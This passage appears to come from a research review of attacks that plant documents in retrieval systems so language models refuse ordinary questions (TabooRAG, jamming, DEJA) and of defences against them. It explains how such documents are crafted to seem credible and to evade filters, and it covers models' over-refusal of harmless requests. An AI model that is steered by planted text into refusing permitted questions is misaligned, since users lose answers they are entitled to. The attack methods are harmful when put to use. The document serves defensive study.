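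Son and colleagues tested three standard models and a further-trained version of each. In all six, unanswerable questions shifted the activations in much the same direction as sensitive ones. The cosine similarity between the two shifts peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical directions. Classifiers trained to recognise sensitive questions were also 80 to 86% accurate at telling unanswerable questions from their counterparts. A document could therefore raise a model's refusal score just by making a question appear to have no reliable answer.

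The measurements also lack a baseline of ordinary retrieval prompts with no attack in them. The calibration requests came without retrieved documents, so it is unclear how high a normal prompt with five passages would score. The comparison with WDoS and the other attacks only partly makes up for this, since their prompts also contained planted text.

### Models share many mistakes

Models can agree for reasons other than safety training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

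Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These were exam questions, which safety training is unlikely to affect much. Models could therefore react alike to a blocking document because they learned from similar text and developed similar weaknesses. Comparing refusals with false answers would help. Li and colleagues already have the data, because they also used PoisonedRAG and AuthChain to make the same nine models give false answers, but they report agreement statistics only for TabooRAG. If the models accepted the same false answers about as consistently as they refused the same questions, the agreement in refusals would be weak evidence about the effect of safety training.

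Research on jailbreaks also suggests that ordinary training data can make models share a weakness. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested over 10,000 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it had worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented harmless text in similar ways.

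Angell and colleagues then trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks developed on the imitators became more effective against the original models, even though the imitators were not trained on those models' answers to harmful requests. The result may not carry over to blocking attacks, because jailbreaks make models comply instead of refuse. Neither Angell and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured how much safety training data any two models share, which would test the hypothesis more directly.

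### Stronger documents and believable ones

Documents would also fall on a single scale, from those that block few models to those that block many, if some were simply stronger than others. "Stronger" here only means that a document works on more models, so it doesn't explain why. The document might describe a more alarming danger or tell a more believable story, or the evidence in the rest of the prompt might be weak.

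Weak evidence can have only a limited effect on the success rate, because TabooRAG worked nearly as well when the prompt contained every document known to hold the answer. Weak evidence may still contribute to the agreement among the nine models, since the retriever selects the same passages for all of them, and a question with poor evidence could be easier to block on each.

How believable the document is probably matters more. PoisonedRAG's success with false answers showed that the nine models often accepted planted facts unrelated to safety. A model that believes contaminated tea is under investigation might decline to recommend a brand because it doubts its other sources, without applying any safety rule.

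AuthChain, which relies on invented evidence and authority, can be roughly compared with TabooRAG. When AuthChain's documents reached GPT-5.2's prompt on NQ, they blocked about a third of the questions, compared with 93% for TabooRAG. This suggests that a believable document blocks more questions if it also presents them as risky. However, the adapted AuthChain also targeted a refusal that mentioned harm, so it had some safety content too, and TabooRAG had the advantage of testing each draft on a surrogate until the surrogate refused.

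An older result suggests the opposite. When Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 write short blocking passages, those claiming the answer was unavailable blocked more NQ questions than those claiming it was unsafe, on all six models tested. The models were older and the passages much simpler than TabooRAG's, but a safety reason evidently isn't always more persuasive than an ordinary one. To separate the two explanations, researchers could write documents as detailed as TabooRAG's but with a harmless reason for not answering, such as missing records.

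A prompt template that stresses safety also had mixed effects. With it, TabooRAG's success rate rose on four of the nine models and fell on five, including all three Qwen models. If safety criteria cause the refusals, such a template might be expected to produce more of them. The template also differed from the original in other ways, so this isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, but it suggests that the models apply their criteria differently.

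### One writer for every document

GPT-5.2 wrote all the documents in the main tests, which could explain some of the agreement between models. If it produced a convincing danger for only some questions, many models would refuse those questions and few would refuse the rest.

Transfer doesn't depend on that particular model writing the documents, since those written by Qwen3 32B transferred to other models about as well. But Li and colleagues did not repeat the agreement analysis with Qwen3 32B's documents. Doing so could show whether the same questions remain easy to block when a different model writes the documents. If they do, the agreement would come partly from the questions or the passages retrieved with them. If not, it would depend more on how each document was written.

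### Telling models to say "I don't know"

The instruction to reply "I don't know" when the documents contain no answer is very unlikely to have caused the refusals. When Li and colleagues removed it, 206 of 212 "I don't know" replies became explicit refusals.

The test is weaker evidence that safety training caused the refusals. Once the standard phrase is gone, a model that distrusts its documents also has to decline in its own words, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers distinguished such a reply from a safety refusal. They also didn't rerun any "I don't know" replies from before the attack. If those mostly turned into plain statements that the documents had no answer, the contrast would be much stronger evidence for safety training.

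### What the credibility test measured

TabooRAG's documents contain invented details, such as specific events and recent dates, to make the danger believable. To find out how much these details matter, Li and colleagues removed parts of the instructions to the writer and tested the resulting documents on NQ with GPT-5.2. A small language model first screened each document and rejected those that looked fabricated. The researchers set its threshold to pass about 95% of genuine passages.

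The attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 11.1% without the specific details, and the researchers conclude that these details are essential. The last column of the table is the share of questions blocked divided by the share of documents that passed the screen.

| Documents | Passed the screen | Blocked | Blocked among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 96.3% | 75.0% | 78% |
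| No required writing style | 89.8% | 69.4% | 77% |
| No dates | 93.5% | 67.6% | 72% |
| No specific details | 14.8% | 11.1% | 75% |

The screen caused most of the fall. Only 14.8% of the documents without details passed it, but those that did made GPT-5.2 refuse about as often as the full versions. The experiment therefore shows that details help a document pass this particular screen, but it provides little evidence that a document needs them to make GPT-5.2 refuse.

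The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 ignores the details either. The percentages fit a sample of 108 questions, so only 16 documents without details passed the screen, and 12 of them blocked an answer. With so few documents, the true blocking rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The screen may also have let through only the most believable documents. Running all the documents without a screen would show whether GPT-5.2 ignores the details.

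The researchers also suggest that dates make a document more credible to GPT-5.2, because removing them lowered the success rate more than the pass rate. The difference is only a few questions, so it could be chance.

### The missing comparison

All nine target models had safety training, so these tests don't show how TabooRAG would affect a model without it. The obvious experiment is to remove a model's refusals, for example with the edit that Arditi and colleagues made to Llama 2, and plant the same documents in a system that uses the edited model. TabooRAG should block far fewer questions on the edited model than on the original if it works by triggering safety training, but about as many if models mainly believe the document or obey the rule it describes.

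Either result is possible. In Steinberg and Gal's robot tests, a similarly edited Qwen model halted in response to false warnings about as often as the unedited version.

The experiment would need a control. Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance share much of one direction, so an edit that removes safety refusals may also weaken admissions of ignorance. TabooRAG might then succeed less often only because the model had become worse at declining for any reason. As the control, researchers could also plant documents that say the answer is unknown but mention no danger. A much larger fall in success for TabooRAG than for those documents would support the safety explanation.

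Another option is to use one model in languages where its safety training has had different effects. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares refusal directions computed from prompts in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in all four languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were too weak to control refusals reliably in any language, including their own. Models complied with only 6% of harmful requests in English after removal of the Bashkir direction and 33% after removal of the Tajik direction.

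This suggests that safety training has to work in a language before prompts in that language yield a working refusal direction. If TabooRAG depends on safety training, it should be less effective when the question and documents are in Bashkir or Tajik. But a model probably also understands those languages less well, so researchers would first have to confirm that it could answer the questions and follow the planted document.

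## Defences and what they cost

To work, a blocking document must enter the collection, reach the prompt and influence the model's reply. An operator can intervene at any of these stages, or change how the model refuses. Researchers have tested many such defences, most of them taken from work on jailbreaks, planted instructions or false answers.

Li and colleagues ran the broadest tests. They used a retrieval system built on GPT-5.2 to try defences one at a time against TabooRAG, the attack that makes an ordinary question look risky. The table gives the share of questions that the attack still blocked with each defence in place.

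| Defence | Stage | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Injection filter on uploads | Before indexing | 73.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Plausibility check | Before indexing | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier | Before indexing | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Paraphrased question | Retrieval | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Injection filter on retrieved passages | Retrieval | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
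| Relevance check | Retrieval | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Second check of refusals | Generation | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |

A different defence did best on each dataset, and the attack still blocked between 43.8% and 76.0% of questions. Most of these results appear to come from a single run with 108 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), 153 from MS-MARCO and 65 from HotpotQA, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The tests also don't measure how many answers users would lose to each defence when nobody is attacking.

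### Before indexing

The simplest defence is to limit who can add documents. An operator who indexes only material from trusted staff shuts out most attackers, but also loses the reviews, forum posts and web pages that many of these systems exist to search. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify every document in open collections like these. The restriction also doesn't stop a trusted employee who wants to hide complaints about their own work.

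Limiting edits would have smaller drawbacks. Jamming finds blocking words by trying thousands of versions of a document, so an operator could stop it by allowing only a few edits a day. The limit would not hinder TabooRAG, because its attacker uploads one finished document.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao recommend ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing to keep attackers from altering prompt templates on a user's own computer. If many requests start to fail, they recommend checking the whole pipeline manually.

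Operators can also screen each upload automatically. Prompt-Guard, the injection filter in the table, was far more effective against the older blocking attacks than against TabooRAG. Li and colleagues applied it only to new uploads, to avoid filtering out genuine documents already in the collection. They evidently expected it to flag some of those documents, but don't report how many genuine uploads it would reject.

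The plausibility check uses a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The model compares each document with two statements, one calling it a plausible web, wiki or forum document and the other calling it fabricated. The document's score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{plausible}}}{p_{\text{plausible}} + p_{\text{fabricated}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the document supports that statement. TabooRAG's documents passed this check about as often as genuine passages did, so it gave almost no protection.

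The fake-news classifier, trained on news articles labelled real or fake, did better, probably because many TabooRAG documents resemble news reports of investigations and recalls. It lowered the attack's success on NQ from 76.3% to 53.7%, the best result on that dataset. It made almost no difference on MS-MARCO, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because the more varied questions there led to documents that read less like news.

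The researchers set that classifier's threshold to reject about 5% of genuine passages, so when attacks are rare, most of the passages it rejects are genuine. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is a blocking document and the classifier stops 30% of them, roughly its effect on NQ. It would reject nearly 1,700 honest uploads for every blocking document it stopped. A stricter threshold would stop more attacks but also reject more honest uploads. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for RAGuard, a filter for poisoned text. On MS-MARCO, one variant had a false-negative rate of 35% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, while another had rates of 5.9% and 46%.

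The attacker in these tests didn't know about the classifiers. All three are public models, so an attacker who knew about them could run every draft through them and keep only those that pass. The 53.7% is therefore probably the best this classifier would achieve, and its benefit could disappear once attackers expected it.

### At retrieval

Jamming documents contain strings of unrelated words, which a filter can detect by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

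$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

where *p*_i is the probability that the model gives token number *i* after reading the ones before it. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1/16, the perplexity would be 16.

Shafran and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to measure the perplexity of about 680 jamming documents and 250 genuine ones. The average was 290.64 for the jamming documents and 15.93 for the genuine ones. A randomly chosen jamming document scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine one about 95% of the time (the paper gives the complementary figure, 0.05). They warn that an attacker could evade a perplexity filter by making the search that generates jamming documents also favour natural-sounding text, but they didn't test this.

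Li and colleagues found that MutedRAG's documents also had high perplexity, but that the perplexity of TabooRAG's documents overlapped with that of genuine passages. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that documents from their DEJA attack also evade perplexity filters. TabooRAG and DEJA both use language models to write their documents, so the text is fluent. A perplexity filter therefore helps against gibberish but is almost useless against these newer attacks. It may also reject genuine text with high perplexity, such as tables or product codes.

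An operator can also have a model paraphrase each question before the search. Shafran and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for five paraphrases of each of 50 NQ questions and left the jamming documents unchanged. The documents blocked answers to 10 to 16% of the paraphrases on Llama 2 7B and 2 to 10% on the other five models, far fewer than with the original wording. In 17 of the 18 tests, the documents still reached the prompt for 59 to 79% of the paraphrases. So paraphrasing worked mostly because the jamming words lost their effect, as might be expected, since they were fitted to one exact prompt.

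Even without an attack, paraphrasing also changed which questions the system could answer. Averaged over the six models, about 10% of questions lost an answer and 9% gained one. The total hardly changed, but individual users could lose answers for no visible reason. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote a question about why people celebrate Holi in Hindi, and Llama 2 7B took it to be about Passover. Each paraphrase also requires another model call, which costs money and can add several seconds. If a system offers only a fixed list of questions, an attacker may be able to predict the paraphrases and prepare a document for each.

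Paraphrasing helped against TabooRAG only on MS-MARCO, where the attack's success rate fell from 68.5% to 43.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that rewording doesn't reliably stop a question from retrieving a document with the same meaning. They don't report how many documents still reached the prompt, so it is unclear why MS-MARCO was different.

Retrieving more documents weakened jamming but generally made TabooRAG more effective, so it is not a general defence. It also lengthens the prompt. Some prompts with seven documents were already too long for the older models that Shafran and colleagues used.

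### Why some filters seemed to help the attacker

A system can also filter passages after retrieving them. In one test, GPT-5.2 scored each passage for relevance to the question, and the system dropped those that scored below 0.5 out of 1. This helped somewhat on HotpotQA and little elsewhere. TabooRAG documents are designed to be relevant, so a relevance filter is unlikely to drop them. Filtering also requires at least one more model call per passage.

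In another test, Prompt-Guard screened the retrieved passages instead of the uploads. The attack's success rose slightly on NQ and from 68.5% to 71.2% on MS-MARCO. Paraphrasing the question also seemed to raise success on HotpotQA, from 94.5% to 95.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove genuine passages but miss the blocking document, which leaves the model with less evidence against it. A paraphrased question may also happen to match the blocking document better than the original.

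The increases are weak evidence for either explanation. They amount to less than one question each on NQ and HotpotQA, and the increase on MS-MARCO is about four questions, which is close to the normal variation between runs.

On all three datasets, the attack succeeded more often when Prompt-Guard screened retrieved passages than when it screened uploads. The gap was largest on HotpotQA, where the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time with retrieved passages screened and 76.0% with uploads screened. The same classifier judged the blocking documents in both cases, but screening uploads left the genuine documents alone, and the retriever could still fill all five places in the prompt. Screening after retrieval could leave some of them empty. An operator with only one such filter should probably use it to screen documents before they are indexed.

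### At generation

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that appear in documents. Shafran and colleagues tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Both separate the user's instructions from the supplied data. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains a planted instruction. SecAlign also trains it to avoid the response that the planted instruction asks for.

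The test used three models, three target refusals and 20 questions. The jamming search blocked 42% of questions on average without a defence, 56% with StruQ and 11% with SecAlign. StruQ raised the search's success in eight of the nine combinations of model and refusal. The researchers point out that StruQ protects better against ready-made instructions than against optimised text, which explains weak protection but not the increase in blocked questions. With 20 questions per test, any single difference could be due to chance, though eight increases out of nine probably aren't.

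StruQ reduced the success rate of the plain instruction to refuse from 40–70% to 10–25% on Llama 3 8B and Mistral. It gave no such protection on the original Llama 7B, where one rate rose from 45% to 60%. SecAlign held the plain instruction to 10% or less on every model. It may also make the model ignore legitimate instructions, a risk Shafran and colleagues mention but didn't measure.

Neither they nor Li and colleagues tried these methods on TabooRAG. GPT-5.2 already ignored nearly all of MutedRAG's planted instructions but still refused after reading TabooRAG's documents, so more training of this kind seems unlikely to solve the problem.

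A system can also check each refusal before showing it to the user. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the question, the retrieved passages and the refusal, and decide whether the passages supported the refusal. They counted unsupported refusals as failed attacks, although a real system would still have to produce an answer. Even so, TabooRAG's success rate fell by less than three percentage points on every dataset. The checking model read the same blocking document, which gives a reason for refusing. The check might work better against jamming or MutedRAG, whose text gives no good reason to withhold the answer, but Li and colleagues tested it only on TabooRAG.

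### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any one retrieved passage can influence the answer. It divides the passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's reply. It then combines the replies into a final answer.

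There are two proposed ways to combine the replies. In the first, the system extracts keywords from each reply and keeps those that appear in enough replies. If six of ten replies name "Mount Everest" and one names "Mount Fuji", it keeps only "Mount Everest". The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. In the second, the model predicts the next word separately from each group of passages, and the system combines the probabilities before choosing a word. Each group's influence is limited because it can't give any word a probability above 1.

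This design allows a mathematical guarantee. Let *r*′ be a reply under attack, *a* the correct answer and *M* a measure of quality. RobustRAG has robustness *τ* on a question if

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau$$

for every reply that an attacker could cause by planting up to a fixed number of passages, whatever they contain. When *M* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *τ* = 1 means that no such attack can prevent the correct answer.

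On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions. It reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and planted-instruction attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

Those experiments involved wrong answers and hijacked outputs, not refusals. But the guarantee also applies to blocking, because it holds whatever the passages contain, and a system that gives the correct answer hasn't refused. This is the only defence here whose protection doesn't depend on what the blocking document looks like. The other 62% of questions have no guarantee, although many attacks on them would presumably fail too.

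RobustRAG needs more useful passages than malicious ones. With one malicious passage among ten, as the main experiments assumed, a question that only one genuine passage can answer gets no protection. Answers to questions like HotpotQA's, which combine facts from different documents, could get worse even without an attack, because the facts may be split across groups. If each of ten passages forms its own group, the keyword method needs 11 model calls instead of one.

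*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines checks at upload, retrieval and generation, and uses a panel of models from three vendors. It reduced the success rate of planted false answers from 79% to 1% in tests with 100 questions. The attacker hadn't adapted to the defence and aimed to cause false answers rather than refusals.

A panel looks less promising against TabooRAG, which transfers well between vendors. In tests by Li and colleagues, TabooRAG blocked about 66% of questions on the average model. If three such models refused independently, at least two would refuse about 73% of the time, so a majority vote would do worse than a single model. Accepting an answer from any of the three would cut the refusal rate to about 29% if refusals were independent, or to very roughly 40% given how often different models refuse the same questions. But the panel would then be only as cautious as its least cautious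 model on borderline requests, including harmful ones.

### Guardrails

Guardrails, the separate filters that screen requests, have the same problem. Zhang, Xiong and Mao took two defences that other researchers had developed against jailbreaks and tested them against short texts that make a guardrail or a safety-trained model reject everything. One defence randomly changes a few characters in the request to try to stop the attack text from working. The other adds a second optimised text to counteract the attacker's.

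With the defences in place, the attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Even without an attack, the defences reduced the share of unsafe requests that the guardrail detected to below 30% and raised the share of harmless requests that it rejected to above 10%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that the defences make the guardrail ineffective.

### Changing how the model refuses

If a model refused fewer harmless questions in general, attackers might find it harder to block. Maskey and colleagues tried this with SafeRAG-Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes. The adjustment is the average difference **v** that they had measured between harmless questions the model answered and those it refused because of harmful passages. They add it at one layer for every token:

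$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the activation at token *t*, and *α* sets the strength of the push toward answering.

Steering cut refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.7% to zero on Qwen1.5 7B, with no retraining. Maskey and colleagues chose the layer and strength that produced the most direct answers on part of the test set, so the results may be somewhat inflated. They also didn't penalise settings for answering harmful requests. They say the method preserves legitimate refusals but give no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering. Some of those refusals may well have disappeared too, because the same steering applies to every prompt.

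The steering-vector paper didn't test its method against deliberate attempts to trigger refusals. The method might work, since TabooRAG also moves a model's activations toward refusal, but TabooRAG's documents are quite different from the plainly harmful passages used to derive the steering vector.

Other defences change how the model is trained. *FalseReject* (2025) is a resource for teaching models, through structured reasoning, to judge sensitive-sounding requests by their context. OpenAI researchers describe training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that focuses on whether the model's output is safe instead of on whether to refuse the request, so the model can give the safe part of an answer. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Li and colleagues set out to test either approach against blocking attacks. OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5, so GPT-5.2 probably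 had some of this training, yet it was the model that TabooRAG blocked most often.

Partial answers may also just change the form of the failure. Asked for safe tea brands, a model that treats a contamination scandal as real might explain how to read a label without naming a brand. DEJA is designed to produce this kind of reply. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama 2 and Mistral, and report that it produced vague answers more than 79% of the time and outright refusals less than 15% of the time. A second check of refusals would miss most of these failures because the model hasn't refused.

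### When the warning is genuine

A system that ignored every mention of danger would defeat TabooRAG, but it would also recommend a tea that a regulator had just recalled. In the robot study, prompts that told models to distrust what they heard also made them ignore most genuine hazards. A system that ignored legal restrictions would have a similar problem. In one example from Li and colleagues, the user asks for someone's identity and the planted document is a fake protective order. If the order were real, the model would be right to withhold the name.

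RobustRAG would have trouble here too. It protects users by outvoting a single unusual document, and a new recall notice may be the only document in the collection that mentions the danger.

The case for tolerating some false refusals rests on unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is genuine, *H* the harm of ignoring a genuine one, and *C* the cost of refusing because of a false one. Refusing is better when

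$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If ignoring a real warning is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the model should refuse whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true. A user who gets no answer about tea can look elsewhere, but one who drinks contaminated tea can't undo having drunk it.

This argument is reasonable for accidental over-refusal, but weaker when somebody is deliberately causing the refusals. The probability *p* depends partly on how systems respond. If a single alarming document can make a model refuse, more people will plant such documents, and a smaller share of warnings will be true. An attacker also chooses which questions fail, so even an overall refusal rate of 1% could mean that nobody gets an answer about noise at the hotel whose owner planted the document.

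A refusal can also be the more dangerous outcome. A manufacturer could plant a document that makes the system refuse questions about whether its heater is safe, so users would not see the recall notice. Zhang, Xiong and Mao warn that blocked requests could harm public health when the system is used in healthcare. In such cases *C* is no longer small, and the imbalance in harm that justified caution disappears.

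A model could instead answer the question and report the warning along with its source. For example, it might name the tea brands that other documents recommend and add that one page describes a contamination investigation. However, the user still sees the attacker's false rumour, which may be enough for somebody who wants to damage a competitor. This approach also can't comply with a genuine order to keep a name secret, because the answer would reveal the name.

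The system could also check whether the warning is genuine, for example by looking for the recall on the regulator's site or the order in court records. None of the defences Li and colleagues tested does this. The second check of refusals comes closest, but it tests only whether the retrieved passages support the refusal, not whether they are true. Looking up each claim would take time, and attackers could invent investigations that no public register would list. A fair test would also need questions whose retrieved documents include genuine warnings, since a defence that suppressed every warning would look perfect in a test where all the warnings are false.
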